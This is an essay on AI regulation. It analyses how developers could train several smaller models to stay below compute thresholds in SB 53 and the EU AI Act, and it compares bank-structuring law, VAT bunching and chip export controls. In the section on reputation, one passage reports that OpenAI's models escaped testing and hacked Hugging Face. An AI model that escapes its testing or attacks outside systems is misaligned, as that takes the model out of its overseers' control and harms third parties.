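| Extra avoidable loss per model | None | 6% | 27% |
| Time lost | None | 3 months | 11 months |
| Cost of training compute | $105 million | $69 million | $105 million |
| Yearly cost of SB 53 (assumed) | $8 million | None | None |
| Running cost per answer | 1 | 0.8 | 0.45 if one model answers, 2.2 if all five do |

Splitting looks worse than training a smaller model. The smaller model also avoids SB 53, costs $36 million less to train than the five models and is better than any of them. The company would prefer the five only if specialising them and using them together more than made up for their higher cost and lower individual quality. In that case, it might want the five models even without the law.

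This holds for richer companies too. A developer that could afford 10^27 operations might train ten models just below 10^26. The nine extra models would cost about $620 million, and the developer would gain only what ten such models can do that one can't.

Complying is probably better still. The $8 million saved is 0.4% of the company's revenue. The company could easily lose more than that in sales if customers notice that its model is three months behind its competitors'.

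Legal risk currently adds little to the calculation, because none of the American laws treats the five models as one. If a court did, the company might have missed one framework, three transparency reports and four quarterly summaries in a year. SB 53 caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation, so the company would owe at most $8 million if each missing document counted as one violation. The California attorney general enforces the law, and only large frontier developers can incur the penalty, so a company with less than $500 million in revenue has even less reason to restructure its models.

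Companies that already have a model above 10^26 operations would gain very little from splitting. SB 53's main duties fall on the developer, so a company with one such model must keep its framework and report incidents even if it splits the next one. Splitting would mainly let it avoid a transparency report. The companies with the most to gain, and there can't be many, have more than $500 million in revenue and are about to train their first model above 10^26.

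The EU gives developers a stronger reason to stay below its threshold, but also makes that harder. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which for this company would be about $60 million. But the company would need at least fifteen models to get below 10^25. Each would have about 50% more avoidable loss than the single model and be about 18 months behind, and the Commission could still designate one of them as having systemic risk.

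The damage to a company's reputation is harder to estimate. Many engineers and managers would have to know that the company had split a model, and any of them could tell a journalist. Large AI companies have also taken public positions that would make splitting embarrassing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it after OpenAI's own models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI may have acted partly out of self-interest, since large companies can bear compliance costs more easily than small rivals. Still, it would be hard for OpenAI to publicly ask for a stricter law while avoiding the current one.

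### How heavier duties would change the calculation

Developers' incentives to split models could be quite different in a few years. In November 2026, California published recommendations for mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They aren't law, but if enacted they would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and let it cap the use of AI to design its successors.

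Duties like these can cost far more than paperwork because they can delay or stop a product. If outside testing caused a one-month delay to a model that would have earned $1 billion a year, the company would lose about $83 million in sales, ten times the assumed yearly cost of SB 53. A cap on research could cost even more. To avoid such losses, a company might find it worthwhile to use a group of small models instead, even an inefficient one.

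The effect of new duties on deliberate splitting would depend on whom they cover. The recommendations say that all AI companies should follow the state's baseline standards. If the legislature applied the duties regardless of training compute, no company could avoid them by splitting a model. If it applied them only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, companies would have a much stronger incentive to stay below that threshold, and the legislature would have good reason to pass a clause against splitting at the same time.

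### How companies behave at other thresholds

Companies in other fields redesign products and businesses to fit under legal limits, sometimes very quickly. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, did this twice in response to US export controls.

In October 2022, the US restricted exports to China of chips that had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. By November, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later made the H800, a similarly limited version of its newer H100. Nvidia was open about this, saying the A800 passed the government's test and nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit.

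The change didn't hinder Chinese developers much. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which has 37 billion parameters active for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, the training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold.

In October 2023 the US removed the data speed test, so the A800 and H800 needed licences. It also added a limit on performance density, a chip's processing score divided by its area in square millimetres. This was to stop buyers from getting the same power from a larger number of smaller chips, which is a form of splitting.

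The density limit works because cutting a chip in half doesn't change the ratio of its score to its area. A chip with a score of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 6. Each half would have a score of 2,400 and an area of 400, so its density would also be 6, just above the top limit of 5.92. However, the rule exempts chips with a score below 1,600, so it wouldn't cover quarters of the same chip.

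Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a score of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, just under the rule's lower limits of 2,400 and 3.2. The US began requiring a licence for the H20 too in April 2025.

Nvidia had far more at stake than an AI developer has under SB 53. China and the other affected countries had provided 20% to 25% of its data centre revenue, or around $3 billion of the $14.5 billion total in the quarter to October 2023. Nvidia could protect that revenue by changing one feature of a chip it already made. The episode suggests that companies will work close to a legal limit when the reward is large and the change is cheap, but neither condition currently holds for splitting a model.

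The UK's value added tax (VAT) shows how a large number of small firms behave. Since April 2024, a business has had to register once its taxable sales over twelve months pass £90,000. A hairdresser with sales of £89,000 would owe nothing, but if she had sales of £91,000 and couldn't raise her prices, she would owe about £15,200 a year, less the VAT on her purchases.

*VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching* (Liu, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021) used tax records from 2004 to 2014, when the threshold was lower, and found an unusually large number of firms just below it, a pattern economists call bunching. But almost half of the firms below the threshold had registered voluntarily. Registered firms can reclaim the VAT on their purchases, and their business customers can reclaim the VAT they are charged. Bunching was more common among firms that bought little and sold mostly to the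 public.

So one firm can want to stay below a threshold that another wants to cross. An AI developer that sells to banks or governments may want to show that it follows a safety law, because its customers will ask about safety anyway. One that sells entertainment apps to the public would benefit less. The tax records also don't show how each firm stayed below the threshold. Some owners turn away work, some hide sales, and others divide the business in two, which UK tax law has special rules against.

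AI companies have themselves faced accusations of arranging deals to avoid merger review. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two founders of the AI company Inflection and most of its staff, and licensed its models, reportedly for about $650 million in total, without buying the company. The Wall Street Journal reported that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid review. Microsoft said that hiring talent promotes competition and that regulators shouldn't treat it as a merger. Britain's competition authority decided in September 2024 that the deal counted as a merger, but cleared it.

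Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, another AI company, in June 2024. Adept said its original plan would have required a lot of time raising money for its models. That is believable, since training models is expensive and many smaller developers have struggled to pay for it. It's also believable that Amazon's lawyers liked a deal that was less likely to face a long review. An outsider can't easily tell how much each reason mattered.

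A developer accused of splitting a model could likewise cite running costs, because the five-model product in the table is cheaper to run if a router picks one model for each request.

### Strong models below the threshold without splitting

Pistillo and Villalobos describe loopholes that developers could use, rather than cases in which they did. A lack of known cases wouldn't prove much, because a developer that stayed below a threshold would have no duty to disclose how.

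Powerful models below 10^26 operations aren't good evidence of splitting either. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. That count includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification cited by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter on the post points out that Kaplan said only "most", so Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may be above the threshold. If they are, Anthropic is a frontier developer anyway and would gain almost nothing by keeping its other models below it.

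Better training methods explain these models more simply. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations takes

10^26 / 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25

a year later, and about 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. It passes below the EU's threshold after about 15 months. With the slower estimate that efficiency doubles every nine months, this takes two and a half years. Either way, a developer can end up below a fixed threshold with a model as strong as those the legislature meant to cover, without trying to avoid anything.

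Progress may also have sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's published figures for 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. A logarithmic measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Larger training runs could explain part of this acceleration, but if better methods explain much of it, strong models will fall below a threshold of 10^26 sooner than the sixfold estimate implies.

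Efficiency gains and deliberate avoidance should leave different patterns. As methods improve, models should be spread over a wide range of training compute below 10^26 operations, depending on developers' budgets and what they are building. Avoidance should produce a cluster of models just below 10^26 and a gap just above it, much as British firms bunch below the VAT threshold. Splitting in particular would show up as several models of similar size that one company trains at about the same time and sells only as a set.

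Finding fewer models above a threshold than expected wouldn't be enough to show that developers were deliberately splitting them. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, compared with about 20 that Pistillo and Villalobos counted at the end of 2024. If the number turns out lower, developers may have needed less compute than the forecast assumed.

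Looking for a cluster requires accurate figures for training compute, and few developers publish them. Kaplan says that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. A 20% error could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold, so a cluster or a gap in today's public estimates could easily be an accident. Regulators could run the test properly if developers also had to report the compute of models somewhat below the threshold.

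## Simpler changes that might make a clause unnecessary

Instead of writing a clause against splitting, a legislature could lower the compute threshold, let a regulator designate dangerous models below the threshold, or regulate companies by their size. The company from the earlier examples has $2 billion in annual revenue and trains five models with 3 × 10^25 FLOP each. To test each change, we can ask what this company would have to do to escape it.

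### A lower threshold

The obvious candidate for a threshold is 10^25 FLOP, which the EU already uses. Anthropic put the same figure in a draft federal bill it was circulating in Congress when Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October 2026. The draft would require outside evaluators to assess models for catastrophic risk and would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous one (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

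The number of equal parts a developer needs is its total training compute divided by the threshold, rounded up. The table also shows how far each part would lag behind a single model trained with all the compute, assuming efficiency improves sixfold a year.

| Total training compute | To stay under 10^26 | To stay under 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | 1 model, no lag | 5 models, 11 months |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | 2 models, 5 months | 15 models, 18 months |
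| 10^27 | 10 models, 15 months | 100 models, 31 months |

The example company, in the second row, could no longer stay outside the law with its five models. It would need ten more, which is a lot of work to avoid some reporting duties.

However, a lower threshold gives more developers a reason to split their models, including the developer in the first row, who previously had no reason to. A developer with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would need only two parts to stay under the threshold. The benefit is also temporary, since efficiency gains would take only about 15 months to cancel out a tenfold cut.

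The political objection to a lower threshold is that it reaches too many companies. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. On 30 November, he also argued that rich labs could absorb the costs more easily than small ones. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said the threshold was about 100 times below the leading models, which he put at around 10^27 FLOP.

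That comparison exaggerates the gap. Kaplan said most of Anthropic's 2026 models used under 10^26 operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier, and they were less than ten times above the proposed line. Sacks has a better point about money. At 2024 prices, 10^25 operations of computing cost roughly $7 million, which a well-funded startup can afford, and the price will fall. Even the higher threshold will probably cover many more models than it does now. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites a projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

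Whether the law would reach startups depends on what else is in the definition. Anthropic (2026) published the policy framework behind the draft in June, and it would cover a developer only if both of these are true:

- It develops AI models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

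A startup with $30 million in revenue and a $100 million research budget would be exempt no matter how large its model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the draft a translation of the framework into legislative language. Sacks's objection mostly fails if the bill keeps the company test, but if the bill drops it, he is right that the law would reach small companies. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reported that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had answered a similar complaint in August by saying the company tries to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies".

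The revision that Anthropic announced after the leak concerns a different part of the bill. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic would rewrite the wording on preemption, which determines which state laws the federal law would override. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cimino as also saying it was probably time to re-evaluate the "risk thresholds", by which he meant the amount of harm that counts as catastrophic, such as $1 billion in damage, and not the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

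Preemption matters for splitting because the leaked version would override state frontier laws such as SB 53. If developers then found a way around the federal threshold, states might not be able to close it, and Congress would have to act. The difficulty and expense of evaluations also affect the incentive to split. The draft doesn't require evaluators to have a licence, and Hashim reports that Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. That would be bad for safety, but it would also give developers less reason to split. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation at the end of November that would give them much more reason to split, because it includes evaluators who work inside the company and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

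### Designating a model below the threshold

Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is below the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning from the Act's panel of independent scientific experts. The provider of a designated model has the same duties as if the model were above the threshold. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment, but it must give new reasons.

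Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- test results, including how well the model learns new tasks, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
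- the number of registered end-users.

The Act gives no formula for weighing these factors. The Commission must conclude that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models.

Suppose the example company moves to fifteen models of 10^25 FLOP each. Each is about 18 months behind the single model they replaced, so the Commission would struggle to show that any of them matches the most advanced models. It could more easily show impact if the product were popular, since thousands of businesses would use every model in it. But a group of models that a few hundred people use to design pathogens would have little reach, and the rules most need to cover this kind of product.

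The Commission can't designate the fifteen models as a group, because Article 52 and Annex XIII both refer to "a general-purpose AI model", in the singular. The criterion about tools may partly solve this. If one model plans the work and calls the other fourteen as tools, the Commission could argue for judging the planner by what it can do with their help. The provider would then have duties for the planner. The Commission would still have to designate the specialists one at a time, and a specialist that can do only one narrow task may not be a general-purpose model, in which case the Commission couldn't designate it.

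It's unclear whether the Commission has designated any model below the threshold. The Act requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which a drafter can check. The power to designate is still new, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied only since August 2025, and the Commission could not fine their providers until a year later.

The Commission's power should discourage deliberate splitting even if it is never used, because a developer who spends $100 million restructuring its models can't be sure of escaping the rules. The Commission also has a way to find candidates, since most providers of general-purpose models must record their training compute and give it to the Commission on request, whether or not they are near the threshold. California regulators have no such records for developers below 10^26 operations.

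A legislature that copied this power could let the regulator designate a set of models that a developer offers as one product. The regulator would still have to decide which models belong together, but only in the few cases it chose to pursue. The customer-service company with its three small models would not have to calculate anything. Companies dislike open-ended powers, though. Anthropic's framework would have an agency review the criteria for covered developers every year, but with safeguards against "overbroad discretion". The EU has given its regulator more freedom here than Congress seems likely to. The Commission can also change the 10^25 threshold itself, citing better algorithms or hardware, while the official under the FRONTIER Act could only raise that bill's threshold.

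### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, proposes that the trigger for regulation be a characteristic of the company instead of the model. For example, a law could apply to any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research and development or on computing. The paper cites banking and insurance as industries where the law already regulates firms rather than individual products because the products change too fast.

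Ball and Ramakrishnan argue against compute thresholds partly by pointing to o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. It beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming but almost certainly used too little compute for SB 1047 to have covered it. They also think the definition of training compute will become harder to apply. States would have to decide whether to count the compute wasted when a training run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, and whether to treat a small model as large if it was trained using a better design that a large model discovered. Different states may decide differently, and developers will have a reason to choose whichever counting method keeps them just below the threshold. Regulators would then have to audit training runs, which Ball and Ramakrishnan expect to take a lot of effort without making anyone safer.

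They also note that powerful AI systems already combine several models with other software. A company-based trigger handles this well. Suppose the example company spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research and the law applies above $1 billion. The company spends that much whether it trains one model or fifty, and probably more with fifty, so splitting its models would not keep it under the threshold.

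A company might get under a research spending threshold by splitting into two firms, for example if each spends $600 million and is below the threshold on its own. If one person owns both, a properly drafted affiliate rule adds their spending together, so the owner would have to give up control of at least one. Few founders would do that to avoid safety duties, since the other firm could then sell its models to a competitor. Hiring an outside contractor wouldn't get a company under the threshold, because what it pays the contractor is still research spending.

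Independent firms that each pay for their own work are harder to cover. Four of them could spend $300 million each on a specialist model, and a fifth could license all four and sell the combination. The four would together have spent the same $1.2 billion, but none would have reached $1 billion, and the fifth firm's licence fees may not count as research. Ball has also drafted a statute that treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the result. This identifies who is responsible for the modified model, but doesn't by itself add the firms' spending together.

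A spending test also gives accountants some discretion over when spending counts. If the company buys $3 billion of chips, the law could count all of it in the year of purchase or spread it over five years at $600 million a year. A drafter should specify which.

The larger weakness, which is unrelated to splitting, is that a company's spending doesn't always match the risk its models pose. A lab with a budget of $400 million could train a model with more than 10^26 operations and stay well under a $1 billion limit. A driverless-car company might spend $1 billion a year on AI without building anything that could help someone make a weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan are mainly interested in the five to ten American firms at the frontier, and the spending test works for those firms. They don't claim that it should replace every other kind of AI regulation.

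### Laws that use both tests

Lawmakers can exempt the car company by applying the rules only when both the company and the model are large. SB 53's heavier duties and Anthropic's framework both work this way. The House discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act also added a revenue threshold for frontier developers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

A developer can escape a law that combines a company test with a compute threshold by failing either one. Under Anthropic's framework, the example company has duties because its revenue meets the company test and its five models are each above 10^25. If the same company used the same compute to train fifteen models of 10^25, it would have no duties. The company test protects small firms but does not stop a large one from splitting its models.

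The framework refers to developers of "AI models requiring more than 10^25 training FLOP". This most naturally means that each model must pass the threshold, but someone could read the plural as referring to the models' combined compute. A bill should specify which applies.

Applying the threshold to a company's total training compute would close most of the gap. A law could cover a large company that uses more than 10^26 FLOP in twelve months to train general-purpose models, however many it trains. The example company, at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, would be over the threshold. This is an aggregation rule, but it is easy to apply because nobody has to decide which models work together. It also leaves out small users, since a business would have to train more than 1,300 models the size of the Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter example to reach 10^26 FLOP.

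It would cover some companies that train many mid-sized models and never combine them, such as one that trains a new 10^25 FLOP model every month. That may be acceptable if the duties are light. If they include outside testing of every model, it probably isn't, and the legislature would need a clause that distinguishes models that work together from those that don't.

| Change | Splitting in time | Across computing accounts | Across models | Across companies |
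|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^25 per model | Closed if later training counts | Open if nobody can check the total | Open, but takes about ten times as many parts | Open |
| EU-style designation | Closed if the finished model is capable enough | Mostly closed, since tests don't depend on the accounts | Open unless a part qualifies by itself | Open unless a part qualifies by itself |
| Company spending | Open if spending can move between years | Closed if the company reports all its spending | Closed | Open to firms without a common controller |
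| Company size and a threshold per model | Closed if later training counts | Open if nobody can check the total | Open | Open |
| Company size and total yearly compute | Open if training can move between years | Open if nobody can check the total | Closed | Open to firms without a common controller |

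## What bank reporting law teaches about split transactions

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and anyone with $19,000 could avoid a report by making two trips to the bank. The government has responded with the two tools also available to legislatures regulating AI. An aggregation rule counts related transactions together whatever the customer's reasons, and a criminal offence called structuring covers customers who split transactions in order to avoid a report. The offence has caused most of the problems. The government lost a Supreme Court case over it, and tax investigators later used it to seize money from hundreds of people who had earned it legally.

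### The $10,000 report

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 to make financial institutions help the government detect crime. When a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash, the bank must file a currency transaction report with the Treasury, but the customer does not have to report it.

The $10,000 reporting threshold may soon rise. It was still in force on 13 August 2026, according to *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Congress hasn't updated the reporting thresholds in more than 50 years, according to the Office of Sen. Kennedy's *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape* (2025). The bill it announces would raise the figure to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. A House committee has approved a bill with the same new figure, according to the Office of Rep. Loudermilk's *Rep. Loudermilk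 on Committee Advancing Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that his department was also considering an increase, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

Inflation has made the $10,000 threshold stricter every year, because more ordinary transactions exceed it as prices rise. A price index can correct this, but there is no agreed index of training efficiency for adjusting a compute threshold.

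The Treasury can also lower the threshold where it expects trouble. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) describes an order that requires certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. An AI law could likewise lower the threshold for a dangerous field. Before it was revoked, Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

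### Adding up one day's cash

Suppose a customer makes four cash deposits of $3,000 at the same bank on one day. No single deposit needs a report, but the total is $12,000. Under the aggregation rule, the bank must treat the four as one transaction and file a report if it knows they are "by or on behalf of any person" and total more than $10,000 in one business day.

It doesn't matter why the customer made four deposits. Nor does it matter whether she used four branches or sent an employee with some of the cash, provided the bank knows the deposits are for her. Money deposited at night or over a weekend counts towards the next business day, so $9,500 on Saturday and another $9,500 on Monday count together as $19,000.

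The rule totals deposits and withdrawals separately, so a customer who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $6,000 on the same day hasn't passed the threshold. It also combines only transactions at the same institution. If a customer split a $12,000 deposit evenly among four banks, each would see $3,000 and none would file a report.

The bank's knowledge is the hardest part, because a bank could try to avoid the duty by not looking. The parallel rule for casinos, which FindLaw reproduces, partly deals with this by treating what an employee learns on the job as the casino's own knowledge. An AI law that made aggregation depend on what a company knows would need a similar rule. Otherwise, a company could be treated as not knowing about all its models because each team knew only about its own.

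Banks also have to decide whether to add together the transactions of several businesses with one owner. Under guidance from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that runs the reporting system, this depends on whether the businesses really operate separately, and shared ownership alone doesn't require banks to combine them. FinCEN had earlier dealt with a man who owned three incorporated businesses with separate accounts and tax numbers, but regularly used one business's money to pay the others' expenses.

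FinCEN's approach differs from SB 53's affiliate test, which depends on control. A drafter worried about catching unrelated subsidiaries could borrow it and ask whether the subsidiaries share chips, staff or training data. That would be fairer to a conglomerate whose car and banking divisions train their own models, but harder to apply than a test based on ownership.

### The offence of structuring

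Suppose the customer has $19,000 and deposits $9,500 on Monday and $9,500 on Tuesday. The bank doesn't add the deposits together because they fall on different business days, so it files no report. Only the structuring offence can apply, and only if she divided the money to avoid a report.

The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it an offence to structure a transaction with one or more financial institutions "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements". Attempting this or helping someone else do it is also an offence.

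| Cash deposits | Must the bank add them and report? | Is it structuring? |
|---|---|---|
| Four of $3,000 at one bank on one day | Yes, if it knows they are for one person | Only if the purpose was to avoid a report |
| Four of $3,000 at four banks on one day | No | Only if the purpose was to avoid a report |
| $19,000 in hand, paid in as $9,500 on each of two days | No | Only if the purpose was to avoid a report |
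| A shop's takings of $9,500 a day, paid in daily | No | No, if that is simply when the money came in |

Congress made it a crime in 1986 to split transactions to avoid bank reporting, because prosecutors had struggled to punish the practice under general laws against concealing facts from the government and causing someone else to commit an offence. Some courts accepted those charges, but others held that customers had no duty to arrange their transactions so that banks would report them. An AI regulator without an anti-circumvention clause would face the same problem, since SB 53 doesn't require developers to arrange their training so that a model crosses the threshold.

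The Senate committee's report on the 1986 law gave the example of a person with $18,000 in cash who buys two $9,000 cashier's cheques (cheques drawn on the bank's own funds) on different days. That person could be punished if they split the purchase to keep the bank from reporting it, but not if they had another reason. Someone who split $2,000 into four parts could not be punished, because even a single $2,000 transaction wouldn't need a report.

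### Ratzlaf v. United States

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court decided what a prosecutor must prove about the defendant's state of mind. In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno casino. He had a week to settle the debt, and came back with $100,000 in cash. An official told him the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000, but could take a cashier's cheque for the full amount without a report. The casino lent him a limousine and sent an employee with him to the local banks.

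The banks told Ratzlaf that they also had to report large cash transactions, so he went from bank to bank with his wife and the employee, buying cheques for $9,500 each. At some banks the couple tried to buy one cheque each, learned that the bank would have to report the two together, and cancelled. The aggregation rule worked at each bank, but Ratzlaf got around it by using more banks. He paid the casino $76,000 in cheques, equal to eight at $9,500. Weeks later he gave three other people cash to buy more.

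Prosecutors charged Ratzlaf with structuring. He admitted that he had known about the banks' reporting duty and had divided the cash to avoid it. The trial judge told the jury that this was enough to convict him, whether or not he knew that structuring was illegal. The jury found him guilty, and an appeals court upheld the conviction.

The Supreme Court reversed Ratzlaf's conviction by five votes to four. The section that defined structuring required only a purpose of evading the report, but a separate section set criminal penalties for anyone "willfully violating" this group of reporting laws. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, reasoned that "willfully" had to add a requirement beyond that purpose. Lower courts had read the same word, when applied to the neighbouring reporting laws, as requiring a purpose to disobey the law. The government therefore had to prove that Ratzlaf knew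 his structuring was unlawful.

The majority also rejected the government's argument that nobody would innocently structure a transaction. Ginsburg gave the example of a small business owner who brings $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Other people might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. She noted that people may lawfully split gifts to avoid a tax reporting rule, by giving $10,000 on 31 December and $10,000 the next day. The Treasury had considered making banks tell customers that structuring was illegal, but dropped the idea.

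Justice Blackmun argued in dissent that ignorance of the law is normally no defence and that the purpose requirement already protected innocent people. He reasoned that anyone who sets out to avoid a report must know that the law regulates large cash transactions, and so has fair warning. He thought the tax examples were irrelevant because Congress had specifically banned structuring, and he doubted that the ban would cover the business owner if her deposits were genuinely separate. He also warned that proving knowledge of illegality would be "difficult or impossible in most cases". Ginsburg replied that juries could infer this knowledge from a defendant's conduct.

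I find it hard to call either reading of the statute obviously wrong, but Congress sided with Blackmun.

In 1994 Congress removed structuring from the general penalty section and gave it a separate penalty provision that omits the word "willfully". The maximum is now five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, according to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. Prosecutors must still prove that the defendant knew about the reporting duty and meant to evade it, but they don't have to prove that the defendant knew structuring was a crime.

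Someone drafting an AI law could repeat the mistake that led to *Ratzlaf*. The FRONTIER Act reserves prison for wilful violations of an order restricting a model. If Congress added an anti-splitting clause under the same penalty, courts might again require proof that the developer knew splitting was illegal, even if the clause itself required proof only of purpose. The clause should specify exactly what prosecutors must prove the developer knew.

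### Seizures from people with lawful money

The government could also take structured money without convicting anyone, through civil forfeiture. A judge had to find probable cause before agents could seize the money. To keep it, the government had to show only that a violation was more likely than not.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), examined how IRS investigators used this power. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) drew a random sample of 306 investigations from the 431 in fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which structuring was the main basis for a civil seizure. After dropping five that didn't fit, the auditors could determine the source of the money in 278:

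- In 252 cases (91%), they found no evidence that the money came from a crime or that the owner had used it for one. Most of these owners were businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants and petrol stations.
- In 26 cases (9%), the money was linked to another crime, such as drug dealing or fraud.

Investigators found tax violations in only 21 of the 252 legal-source cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million.

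Investigators relied mainly on patterns in bank records. TIGTA could review the evidence for seizure in 235 cases, and 89% of them included transactions between $9,000 and $10,000. But 29% also included transactions above $10,000, which someone trying to avoid reports would be unlikely to make. In 37%, banks had added up same-day transactions and filed reports, so the government already had some of the information the owner was suspected of hiding. Investigators used interviews with the owners as evidence before the seizure in only six cases.

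When agents interviewed owners, usually after taking their money, some owners explained that their insurance didn't cover larger amounts of cash. The auditors judged that owners gave reasonable explanations like this in 54 of 229 interviews, and in 43 of those cases they found no evidence that agents had considered the explanation. Few owners contested the seizures in court, and only one of the 252 took her case to judgment. She won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

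Many of the owners probably broke the law as Congress wrote it. In 141 of the 229 interviews, the owner knew that large transactions required some kind of form and admitted deliberately staying below $10,000. The IRS correctly responded that structuring cases don't require an illegal source of funds. But that makes the law look worse, because a restaurant owner who dislikes paperwork could lose her savings for avoiding a form about money she earned honestly.

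The agencies involved also had a financial reason to pursue these cases. By September 2015, they had distributed 44% of the $57.5 million forfeited in structuring cases from 2012 to 2015, and nearly all of the distributed money went to state and local agencies.

The IRS announced in October 2014 that it would stop seizing legally earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations with civil seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014, which ended just before the announcement, to 22 in fiscal year 2015. The agency later wrote to about 1,800 owners to tell them how to ask for their money back.

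A policy can change again, so members of Congress sought a permanent limit. Money Laundering News (2017) described one attempt, the RESPECT Act, which would have restricted IRS forfeitures where there was no underlying crime. Congress enacted such a limit in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS can now seize property for structuring only if the property came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal a different crime. The agency must try to notify owners within 30 days, unless a court allows more time. If an owner requests a hearing in time, the IRS must return the property unless a court finds probable cause for both the structuring and the link to crime.

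These limits would have ruled out the 231 seizures in which TIGTA found no other violation. They apply only to the IRS, though, and structuring legally earned money is still a crime.

### What carries over to AI

The aggregation rule is the more useful model for AI. It requires no evidence of motive, and it specifies a group (one person's transactions), a period (one business day) and a total ($10,000). A threshold for the total yearly training compute of a company and its affiliates would work in much the same way.

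The period over which a rule adds up a developer's computing would matter. Banks total cash deposits by the day, so someone can deposit $9,500 every business day for a week, or $47,500 in all, without triggering a report. If an AI rule used calendar-year totals, a developer could use 9 × 10^25 operations in December and 9 × 10^25 in January and stay below 10^26 in both years. A total over any twelve consecutive months would count both. For repeated training of a single model, SB 53 is already stricter than bank law, because it adds up the training with no time limit.

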